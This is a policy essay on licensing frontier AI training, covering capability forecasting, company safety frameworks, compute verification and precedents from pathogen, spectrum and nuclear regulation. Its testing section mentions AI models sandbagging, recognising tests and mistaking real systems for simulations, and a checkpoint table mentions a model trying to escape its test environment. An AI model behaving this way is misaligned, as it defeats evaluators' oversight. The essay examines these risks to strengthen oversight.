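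Even an accurate forecast of loss leaves much about a model's capability uncertain, since models with the same loss can differ as much as GPT-4o and o3 do. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites an earlier finding that only a minority of scaling laws for particular tasks extrapolate reliably. Part of the reason is that loss is an average. A model could get much better at predicting chemistry and slightly worse at predicting everything else, and its loss would barely change. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a method that instead uses the loss on individual tokens and the model's scores so far. Across 66 tasks, it predicted later scores 44 per cent better than a standard method. But it needs data from the early part of the run, so it can't help assess a licence application made before training begins.

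### Gains from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is harder to forecast, and many of the abilities that worry officials come from it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes scores with a curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. A later paper, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), writes it as

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid / *C*)^*B*),

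where *R*₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, *A* is the ceiling, *C*mid is the computation that brings the score halfway to the ceiling, and *B* sets how steeply it rises.

An authority most wants to know the ceiling, but it is hard to estimate from early scores. For example, suppose two training methods both start from zero, with *B* equal to 1. The first has a ceiling of 50 per cent and reaches half its ceiling after 5 units of computation. The second has a ceiling of 100 per cent and reaches half its ceiling after 10 units.

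| Units of computation | Score with the first method | Score with the second method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 47.6% | 90.9% |

Ordinary noise in the test could hide the difference after one unit, but after 100 units one model fails half the time and the other rarely fails.

With stable training methods, longer runs followed the predicted curve closely in the 2025 study. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports more limited success, with forecasts that were highly reliable in mathematics up to about twice the computation already used, but less reliable in coding and planning, which are closer to what a hacker does. Developers make much bigger jumps than that. OpenAI, for example, increased the computation for reinforcement learning more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

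Reinforcement learning may have no general scaling law. The model learns from its own attempts, so the training data changes as it improves. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no scaling law holds for every possible training environment.

Forecasts based on a company's own earlier models can also be wrong. Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of eight of its models on its internal capabilities index and found a rise of about 13.6 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about one point above the line, but Claude Mythos Preview, the model with the unexpected hacking skills, scored well above it. The title of one analysis, *Over eight months of progress in two*, describes the size of the jump. Eight months of progress at the earlier rate would be about 9 points.

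### How companies use capability thresholds

The leading developers already have rules that link dangerous abilities to safeguards. They mostly test a model during or after training, then decide what protection it needs.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability thresholds. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, OpenAI does not release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

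OpenAI classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It had reached that conclusion the night before, from several days of test results and expert assessments. It then paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

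"Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard because it puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer. But OpenAI seems to have learned how capable Astra was from tests, with little notice. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had also pointed out that the framework did not yet specify the safeguards for Critical models. A statute should specify those safeguards before any model reaches that level.

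Anthropic has moved away from fixed safety levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy set out AI Safety Levels, each with required protections, and committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has been in force since July. It centres on a safety roadmap and on risk reports with provision for external review, and covers the old levels only in an appendix.

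External review is useful, but reviewers depend on what the company gives them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal test suites and monitoring. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. A licensing authority could have a legal right to such evidence.

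Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose severe risks without extra protection. Google DeepMind (2025) says it uses early-warning tests and applies safeguards before a model reaches one of these levels. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some fields. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the change but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little external accountability.

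METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares policies across the industry. Twelve cover accountability, but only eight give conditions for halting development, and only seven cover capability elicitation, which means trying hard to draw out what a model can do.

### What tests can miss

Testers who make too few attempts can miss a dangerous ability. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task once in 1,000 attempts. Testers who try 100 times have only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it succeed, while an attacker who tries 5,000 times has a 99 per cent chance. Testers therefore need a large computing budget of their own.

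Tests with people have a similar problem with sample size. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a trial in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. If each group has 20 people, and 2 succeed without the model and 6 with it, the model appears to triple the success rate. But the difference of 20 percentage points has a margin of error of about 24 points, so the model may have made no difference. A trial big enough to settle the matter would require recruiting hundreds of people and supervising them for weeks.

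A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. If it deliberately performs badly, known as sandbagging, a low score doesn't show that it lacks the capability. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the risks for which it is still working on threat models and tests. Models can also mistake real situations for tests, as Claude models did when they treated real systems as part of a simulation in the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed. Testers can disguise a test as ordinary work and compare the results with those of an obvious test, but a capable model may still recognise the disguised test.

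In a commentary on the safety document for Claude Opus 4.6, Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process for making such decisions is "breaking down". An authority that cleared developers based on a single test score would have the same problem.

### Forecasts in pathogen research

American officials have spent a decade trying to regulate pathogen experiments by their likely results. Older rules on dangerous pathogens mostly applied to listed organisms. In 2016 an advisory board proposed extra review for any experiment "reasonably anticipated" to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. This proposal is very close to a capability-based licence, because review would depend on the pathogen the experiment was expected to create,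 whatever organism the scientists started with.

The health department adopted similar wording in 2017 but never explained it. In *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), GAO, Congress's audit office, warned that funding agencies could interpret "reasonably anticipated" inconsistently and recommended a common standard. The department was still working on one in March 2025.

The broader *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) did define an outcome as reasonably anticipated if relevant experts would generally expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". They don't need to be confident, though an outcome that is possible but highly unlikely doesn't count. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order on "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful (White House's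 *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025)). The order required officials to suspend federal funding for such research. It also required them to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days (Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*).

Officials then had to apply the order without a finished policy. In June 2025 the NIH, the main American funder of medical research, announced it would terminate some projects and suspend others. Staff at its infectious disease institute listed projects that might be dangerous and removed those they judged safe. The agency said they had "inappropriately made an assessment", and its deputy director ordered them to submit the full list (OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*). Treatment Action Group, a campaign organisation, cites a *Washington Post* report that this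 added to the list nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies reviewers had considered safe.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, if the research could also significantly harm society. "Seeks" is a purpose test, but it can only count against the applicant. A scientist with a harmless aim still loses funding if the risk is substantial, although a footnote allows reviewers to weigh the benefit of new medicines. An independent body must review research that "could potentially" have one of these outcomes, and should do so within 90 days.

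The policy defines "has the potential" in almost the same words as the 2024 definition of "reasonably anticipated", but it doesn't define "substantial risk". An applicant therefore knows roughly when a risk is worth reporting but not when it is high enough for a ban. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who supports tighter controls, says officials could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive".

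*Discerning dangerous gain of function* (Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how consistently experts can apply such a test. Three specialists, each with at least 15 years' experience, judged 22 virus papers against the seven outcomes. They agreed that nine were dangerous and six were not, and split on seven. Each pair agreed on 79 per cent of the papers on average, compared with about 51 per cent if they had voted at random with the same overall share of "dangerous" votes.

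Real reviewers would probably agree less often. The second and third specialists saw the first one's verdict before giving their own, and all three read finished papers, whereas funders have to decide from a proposal. The published table also lists one paper twice, once with a unanimous verdict and once with a split one, which may be a slip.

In one of the split cases, researchers had moved genes from a highly virulent virus into a harmless one. The first specialist did not consider the experiment dangerous because they did not expect the result to be worse than the virulent virus. But it might well have been worse than the harmless one. AI officials will also have to choose what to compare a model with, so an AI law should specify whether a model counts as dangerous when it only matches models that are already available.

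A licensing law could replace a standard such as "non-trivial likelihood" with a number. Suppose the law requires special safeguards if a model has more than a 15 per cent chance of scoring above 50 per cent on a hacking test, and the developer forecasts a score of 42. If its forecasts have a median error of 4.3 points, the chance of passing 50 is about 10 per cent, assuming the errors are normally distributed and as likely to be too high as too low. With a median error of 21 points, the chance is about 40 per cent. The developer with the better forecasting method would avoid the extra safeguards, which gives companies a good reason to improve their forecasts and publish their past errors.

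### A licence in stages

The authority can postpone part of its decision by permitting training only up to a checkpoint, having testers examine the partly trained model, and then deciding whether the developer may continue. OpenAI did something like this voluntarily in August 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in and the first Astra results, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller runs and tests (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

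The example run shows how a staged licence could work. If the developer follows the 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining with a quarter as much reinforcement learning, the run uses 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total and costs about $83 million. The licence sets a limit for each dangerous skill, based on the safeguards the developer already has.

| Checkpoint | FLOP so far | Cost so far | What testers measure | What stops the run |
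|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the way through pretraining | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | $7 million | Loss, and dangerous skills with hints | Loss below 0.76, or a new forecast with more than a 15 per cent chance of passing a limit |
| End of pretraining | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | $67 million | Dangerous skills after a short trial of reinforcement learning, with tools and documents supplied | A score above a limit, or a failed inspection of the test environment's isolation from the internet |
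| Halfway through reinforcement learning | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | $75 million | The same skills again, and behaviour in disguised tests | A forecast that the finished model will pass a limit, or an attempt to get out of the test environment |

At the first checkpoint, the scaling law in the earlier example predicts a loss of about 0.775. If the measured loss were 0.76, which would normally take about 1.8 times as much computation, the run would be going much better than the developer had told the authority to expect. That isn't dangerous in itself, but the original forecast would no longer be a sound basis for the licence. Forecasting the rest of pretraining from that checkpoint would be only a tenfold extrapolation, well within the hundredfold limit in the 2025 study.

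The second checkpoint comes before the model practises long tasks with tools, which is when containment starts to matter most. The short trial of reinforcement learning is necessary because a model fresh from pretraining may know a lot about hacking but be poor at carrying out a plan. The third checkpoint is at the halfway point because forecasts of reinforcement learning seem reliable only up to about a doubling. These forecasts are worse for coding than for mathematics, so an authority mainly worried about hacking might add another checkpoint at three quarters.

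After stopping, the developer could strengthen its security, accept stricter conditions and apply to continue. A refusal at the first checkpoint also wastes only $7 million, compared with $83 million if the refusal comes when the developer wants to release the model.

Waiting is the main cost. With 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a two-week pause costs $6.7 million, as much as the whole first stage. The authority could let pretraining continue while testers examine a copy from the first checkpoint, and require training to stop only at the other two checkpoints. The authority should also be required to answer within a few days.

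A dangerous ability can still appear between checkpoints. Under the 2026 pathogen policy, researchers who find that their work may meet the definition of dangerous research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report it, they can lose federal funding for up to five years. The same duty in a training licence would give developers a reason to run their own tests throughout training instead of waiting for the official ones.

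## Verifying the run while it is under way

A staged licence works only if the authority can tell how far a training run has progressed. If the licence is based on capability, inspectors mostly need to measure how much computing the developer has used. If it is based on purpose, they also have to find out what the computing was for.

Chips do the same arithmetic whatever the purpose of the run. In the example run, each token of training text takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) = 2.4 × 10¹² FLOP, whether it comes from an oncology paper or a shoe catalogue. An inspector who counted every operation would know the size of the run but not its purpose. To check the purpose, somebody would still have to read the code, the training data and the developer's internal records.

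### Counting the chips

The number of chips a developer can use limits what it can train. An Nvidia H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format developers commonly use for training, and about 4 × 10¹⁴ in practice. The example run would use 10,000 of them for about 139 days. At full speed, they could perform 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, so an authority that knows the number of chips and the dates can be sure that the run is no more than 2.5 times its declared size.

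A national register could follow each advanced chip from the factory to the scrapyard. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor or control AI computing and rates the readiness of each. It rates chip registers "near-term", meaning that they need engineering but no fundamental research. Fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023, so a register could start with a short list of suppliers.

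Someone also has to check the register against what is in the data centre. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify international agreements suggests that inspectors visit data centres to count chips and look for tampering, perhaps under an arrangement like the START nuclear weapons treaty. Ansari rates inspection as usable now, though it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous. Between visits, software could help check a chip's location by timing its replies to servers in known places, since no signal travels faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

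But a register of owners would miss any developer that rents its computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much computing power each large developer uses, and keeps this separate from what the developer owns, because some developers rely mainly on other companies' data centres. A useful register would therefore have to include leases.

### Cloud companies' records

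A cloud company that rents chips to a developer already records the chip type, hours and network traffic for billing. Ansari rates these records as usable now, and they can easily expose a false declaration. Suppose a developer declares a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but its provider charged it for 33 million H100-hours. Each chip would have averaged about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, less than half the usual speed. Breakdowns or an inefficient program may explain the gap, but the inspector has a specific discrepancy to ask about.

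Providers could also warn the authority before a customer crosses the threshold. Under one proposal Ansari describes, a provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and raises a warning at set fractions of the legal limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, so a warning at the halfway point would come at 3.5 million. But a provider can't see what its customers do elsewhere, and a developer could divide its work among several providers. The authority would therefore have to collect the figures from all providers and add them up itself.

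Governments could require cloud companies to ask who their customers are and what they want the computing for. Ansari rates such checks as near-term. There is some precedent for checking identity, since President Biden's revoked 2023 order required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Asking what the computing is for only gives the cloud company another statement of purpose.

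### Logs and electrical signals

During training, developers regularly save copies of the model's parameters, and they can record which data the model processed between one copy and the next. An auditor could start from one saved copy, repeat the training on the recorded data, and see whether the result matches the next copy. If the developer had left part of the run out of its records, the result would not match.

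An auditor wouldn't have to repeat much of the run. Suppose the log divides it into 10,000 segments and 5 per cent of them are false. If the auditor repeats 59 segments chosen at random, the chance of hitting at least one false segment is

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95 per cent.

Fifty-nine segments are about 0.6 per cent of the example run, or roughly $400,000 of computing. Ansari nevertheless classes this kind of proof as "requires R&D", because researchers have not yet developed secure and efficient versions. The proof also covers only the logged run, and the developer may be using other chips for something else.

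Electrical and network signals can help find that other work. Ansari cites programs that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Cloud companies could use these programs today with cooperative customers, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers who try to disguise their work.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) ran a small test of some ways to disguise training. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into an AI chip and fitted a statistical model to two permitted states, idling and answering users. A monitor based on this model treated any current that fit neither state as suspect. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

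That is impressive for a sensor outside the chip. But at the same rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips. They would also have to supervise the first recording, because a corrupt one can make the monitor miss hidden training without any sign of trouble. The method suits buildings where the developer has declared that no training takes place, because where training is declared, the current would look normal whatever the model was learning.

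### Meters inside the chip

H100s already contain counters that track operations. Engineers designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. A purpose-built meter would hold an allowance that falls with each calculation and stop the chip when it runs out. One design uses up to 10,000 security circuits per chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, half a per cent of the 80 billion on an H100.

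Such a meter would suit a staged licence well. The authority could load enough allowance for the first 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and add more only after testers had examined the partly trained model. But nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have the meter. If work began now, enough chips would have it by 2032 at the earliest.

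Some chips also have a secure area that can prove to an outsider that a particular program ran, without revealing the program. A developer might one day use this to show that it left a prohibited dataset out of its training data. In the current versions that Ansari reviews, each proof covers only one chip, but a frontier run needs thousands working together.

| Means of checking | What an inspector learns | Ansari's rating |
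|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Who holds how many | Near-term |
| Inspection of data centres | Whether the chips are there and intact | Usable now |
| Cloud companies' records | Chip-hours that each customer used | Usable now |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who they are, and the purpose they state | Near-term |
| Programs that recognise training | Whether chips are training a model | Usable now with cooperative operators; near-term against evasion |
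| Repeating parts of a logged run | Whether the run happened as recorded | Requires R&D |
| Meters inside chips | Operations performed | Requires R&D |
| Secure areas inside chips | Whether a particular program ran | Requires R&D |

### What current law takes on trust

Present rules use hardly any of this. According to Ansari, the EU's AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary arrangements all relied on developers to report their own computing figures. None set up an independent technical way to check that the figures were right or that developers had reported every run.

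Researchers who work on treaties reasonably worry that today's verification tools are too weak. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, writes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that they "aren't ready to deploy today". But according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes equipment that governments could fit quickly to existing buildings.

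Those works deal mostly with rival governments, which can use borders and armies to hide things. A national authority has an easier job because it can order a cloud company to hand over its records, send inspectors with a warrant and prosecute an executive who lies. Ansari argues that protection against commercial cheats needs only to make evasion cost more than compliance. Surprise inspections, cloud companies' records and a register that includes leases would therefore probably be enough to verify quantity for a domestic licence, and a legislature could require all three without waiting for new hardware.

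### A design for classifying computing by purpose

The closest proposal to a purpose check comes from people who want to slow AI development. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing power among AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published a week later, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how this might work in practice.

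The company would first log every job on its chips, including the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log would also include the code, the datasets and any further jobs or AI agents the job started. For a customer's job, it would record the model, the number of tokens and whether the results feed into training. It would also include the conversation, unless the company has agreed with the customer not to keep it.

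Next the company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and classify the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand. Research goes under "capabilities" if it makes models more capable in any way, even if it also makes them safer. Training a better model obviously counts. So do experiments on algorithms, work on training data, and the use of the company's own models for any of these. Dean and Larsen give an example of the result, and a second example in which the company has moved much of its computing out of capabilities research:

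| Use of computing | First example | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with results that feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| Total that counts as capabilities | 66% | 20% |

The small fourth row matters because a conversation with a customer can become training data for the next model. The company then counts the computing used for that conversation towards capabilities, although it was serving a customer at the time.

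About every two weeks, the company would publish its percentages with an estimate of the error and a list of discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from the "other research" category, with large projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the computing in that category really belonged under capabilities, the chance of the sample including at least one misclassified project would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96 per cent. If only 2 per cent did, the chance would be 45 per cent, but another sample would follow two weeks later. Readers would still have to recognise a misclassified project from the company's own description of it.

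Finally, an independent auditor would verify the report. Lifland says the auditor has to confirm that the computing it can see follows the claimed division and that no other computing exists. Lifland argues that approval before training runs also requires the second check, because a developer could otherwise do an unlicensed run on unmonitored chips. So a capability-based authority still needs audits to provide a complete inventory of chips and enough evidence to rule out a large unlicensed run on any of them. It doesn't have to decide what each experiment was for.

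### What counts as capabilities research

Dean and Larsen admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. Westover and Sheffield (2026) attempt one in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* They want experts to agree on how to classify a job even when they disagree about how much it helps, and they want the definition to hold up when companies reframe their work to get a better label. They start with the simple option of counting everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity, which would achieve both aims, and then exclude some kinds of work, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development".

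Westover and Sheffield allow exclusions for two reasons. Exclusions let companies spend the rest of their computing on safety, and they give outsiders access to the models, which spreads both power and information about what the models can do. If the exclusions prove too hard to judge, Westover and Sheffield would drop the ones for narrow safety work and narrow products.

They would also rather classify too much as capabilities than too little. An auditor who wrongly puts a harmless project under capabilities leaves the company with a little less computing for other capabilities research, but wrongly excluding a project that speeds up AI progress lets the company expand it without limit, and others will imitate it. They don't worry much about jobs that use very little computing, since a mistake there hardly changes the total.

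If a purpose-based licence favours medical research, companies will want the "medical" label, so the safe choice for an authority is to define that category narrowly, even though this will turn away some honest applicants. Under a cap, the safe choice is a broad definition of "capabilities", because companies want to avoid that label.

The categories in the disclosures also do not match the purposes that would matter for licensing. A run to train a medical model and a run to train an advertising model are both capabilities research, so both would be counted in the 64 per cent. To separate them, an auditor would have to divide that figure again by social purpose, but much of the work would serve more than one purpose. For example, an experiment that makes training 10 per cent more efficient helps both models equally.

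One alternative is to let companies use only models above a certain age for AI research. An inspector would then spend less time sorting experiments by purpose and more time checking which model the staff use. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) discuss this rule. They think a compute cap is about as good or slightly better, but are open to changing their minds. Lifland points out that an inspector enforcing such a delay would still have to separate internal work from customers' work and account for all the chips.

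### Anthropic's figures for July

A company can at least do this sort of accounting for itself. In September 2026 Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how the company allocates its computing, among other things. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that from 13 to 20 July, safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing for AI research and development, and research driven by AI took about 12 per cent.

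In Dean and Larsen's first example, other research is 4 parts out of 68, which is also 6 per cent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Dean and Larsen count safety work as capabilities work if it also improves the model. A company could raise or lower its safety share considerably just by switching definitions.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that safety research usually needs much less computing than training a frontier model, so its share of computing doesn't measure the company's overall safety effort. Computing share would also be a poor measure of a declared medical purpose, since even an honest medical developer would use most of its computing on general text.

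### How much an error could hide

Larsen and Dean favour capping capabilities research at 15 per cent. In the blog version of their proposal (Larsen and Dean, 2026), they roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration in which AI systems improve AI. They say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any given detail.

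They don't consider the basic method robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that additional auditing could "limit error to ~6%", even if companies tried hard to cheat. How much that would let through depends on what the 6 per cent is a share of:

| If the error is 6 per cent of | Most a company could use while reporting 15 per cent | Excess over the cap |
|---|---|---|
| The reported capabilities figure | 15.9% | 6% |
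| The work reported as something else | 20.1% | 34% |
| All the company's computing, that is, 6 percentage points | 21% | 40% |

Even the worst case in the table might be tolerable for a cap, because a company that cut its capabilities research from 66 per cent to 21 would still have slowed down a great deal. It would be much less tolerable for a licence. If a company has a million H100s, 6 per cent of them is 60,000 chips, enough to complete the whole example run in just over three weeks. An auditor could therefore approve the company's percentages but miss a run nearly five times the EU threshold. Any statute that uses such disclosures should state the permitted error in chip-hours as well as in per cent.

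### Gaming, secrecy and cost

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, grants that limits on computing are easy to measure and agree to, but thinks they are "fairly easy to game". Dean and Larsen largely concede the point. They worry most about work that a company does on outside computers and about mislabeled capabilities research. They note that both can happen without anyone intending to deceive, since a researcher who wants a project to continue can sincerely come to see it as safety work. For the legal part of their remedy, they would first put the disclosures in the safety framework that California already requires, then move them into financial reports or a regulation with real penalties, so that directors have a strong reason to check the figures themselves.

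Trade secrecy is a more serious objection to checking a training run's purpose than to checking how much computing power it uses. A cloud company can report chip-hours without opening a developer's files. The total is commercially sensitive because it gives rivals an idea of the size of the developer's next model, but it doesn't show them how to build it. To judge purpose, an auditor has to see the code and datasets for each research job, which together reveal the developer's plans for the next year. A leak could erase the developer's lead and give a hostile government methods it would otherwise have to discover itself.

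Auditors could reduce the danger by working inside the company's buildings and taking away only their conclusions. Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, so at least one developer thinks the risk is manageable. But Anthropic is doing this voluntarily, and a licensing law would have to impose it on companies that object. Customers also have secrets to protect. If a company has promised not to keep a hospital's conversations, the auditor can't read them and has to infer their purpose from the account and the amount of use. Ansari thinks perfect privacy and perfect verification are "fundamentally in tension", and better engineering would only ease the conflict.

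The financial burden of an audit depends mostly on the size of the developer. Suppose a thorough audit takes 20 specialists at $300,000 a year each, or $6 million. A company that runs a million H100s at $2 an hour each spends about $17.5 billion a year, so the audit would add 0.03 per cent. For a start-up whose only large run is the $67 million example, the same team would add 9 per cent. An authority could reasonably ask the largest developers for full logs and rely on cloud companies' records and occasional inspections for everyone else.

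## Controlling a change of use after permission

A developer can tell the truth on its application, pass every audit during training and later use the model for something else. Checks for false claims won't catch this, because the claim was true when the developer made it.

Suppose a company spends $83 million on the full example run, including reinforcement learning, to make a medical model. Hospitals pay $30 million a year for it, which is less than the company had hoped. A retailer then offers $100 million a year to use the model as a shopping assistant, and converting it would take another $1 million of training. The $83 million is already spent, so the company compares only what the hospitals and the retailer will pay from now on. A new owner, a bankruptcy or a war could create the same temptation to change the model's use.

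A single fine is a weak remedy because the company earns an extra $70 million for each year that it serves the retailer. It would recover a $100 million fine in less than eighteen months. A daily penalty for unauthorised use would work better, but here it would have to exceed about $192,000, and the authority would have to prove when the use began.

### Airwaves for schools

In 1963 the FCC set aside part of the radio spectrum so that schools could transmit lessons to classrooms. It would not let commercial language schools or dancing academies hold these licences, according to its *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2021). Most schools had neither the money nor the staff to run a transmission network, and mobile companies were later eager to use the same frequencies.

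The FCC first let schools lease spare capacity to commercial companies in 1983, according to its *Transforming the 2.5 GHz Band* (2018). A school that leased its channels had to keep 5 per cent of the capacity for education and provide 20 hours of educational use per channel each week, or about 12 per cent of the hours in a week. Over time, the FCC also came to count internet access as educational use. By 2019, according to the Federal Register (2019), 1,300 holders had 2,193 licences and 2,087 active leases, and only a handful ran networks of their own or otherwise needed dedicated spectrum.

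In July 2019 the FCC voted to end the educational requirement. It reasoned that any teacher with an internet connection could reach far more material than the old channels had carried, and that educational use had become "indistinguishable from the commercial broadband service". The change took effect in April 2020, and schools could then sell their licences to anyone. A coalition of school and library groups asked for the old limits back, but the FCC refused in *Transforming the 2.5 GHz Band* (2020). When the FCC later auctioned the unassigned frequencies, T-Mobile won 7,156 of the 7,872 licences sold, for about $304 million (Telecompetitor's *T-Mobile Wins 91% of Licenses in 2.5 GHz Spectrum Auction*). T-Mobile has also been buying licences from the original holders. NERA's *An Opportunity for Schools Across the United States* (2026), a consultancy's guide for schools with licences to sell,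 counts T-Mobile applications to buy from ten of these holders in the first eight weeks of 2026.

Enforcement came very late. In 2019 Brendan Carr, then an ordinary commissioner, alleged that some national non-profits had spent their spectrum income on political campaigns and a farm (*Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr*). In January 2021, nine months after the requirement had ended, the FCC proposed fines of more than $47 million for several non-profits. One of them, Voqal, had given schools free internet hotspots but could not show that anyone had used them for 20 hours a week. The FCC proposed fining it $8,000 per licence per week for 11 licences over 19 weeks, or $1,672,000, plus $77,000 for having no local committees to advise on programmes. It could not count earlier weeks because the law gave it only one year to act.

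Two of the five commissioners dissented. Geoffrey Starks raised two objections that seem fair. He pointed out that the FCC had earlier refused to explain what counted as educational use and had said it would rely on licensees' good faith. He also noted that the FCC's questions to the non-profits covered only the period up to August 2019, while the fines were for the months from December onward.

The public probably gained from the change, since mobile companies made more use of the frequencies than schools could. Schools also gained rent, equipment and, in some places, internet access at $10 a month. But the holders had received their licences free, for teaching, and could now sell them for whatever a telephone company would pay. A drafter who expects AI developers to ask for similar flexibility could decide in advance who keeps the extra money. The statute should also specify what records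 prove the permitted use, to prevent disputes about it decades later.

### The CIRUS reactor

In April 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, later called CIRUS, as foreign aid. According to NonPro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada paid for the design and manufacture, while India provided the site and labour and promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. The United States supplied the heavy water the reactor needed to run, on a similar promise. But whatever its owner's purpose, a reactor of this kind produces plutonium as it runs, and plutonium can fuel a bomb.

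The agreements left the meaning of "peaceful" open to dispute. At the time, American engineers were testing nuclear explosives for digging and for releasing natural gas. India insisted that it could use the technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosives, according to the National Security Archive. In 1970 the United States told India that it would not consider any nuclear explosive peaceful. At about that time, Canadian officials noticed a "blackout" of Indian statistics on plutonium production, and Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau warned India not to use Canadian plutonium in a nuclear device (National Security Archive, *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*, 2011).

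India exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS on 18 May 1974 and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a State Department cable sent that day, Schneider (1974) reported that India did not accept the American reading of the agreement. Schneider also found "no dissimulation" in what Indian officials had said beforehand about their studies. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) judges India more harshly, saying that it cheated and now admits it was testing a weapon design. That admission makes the harsher judgement more convincing, but the vague wording had given India an argument that Canada and the United States could not settle before the test.

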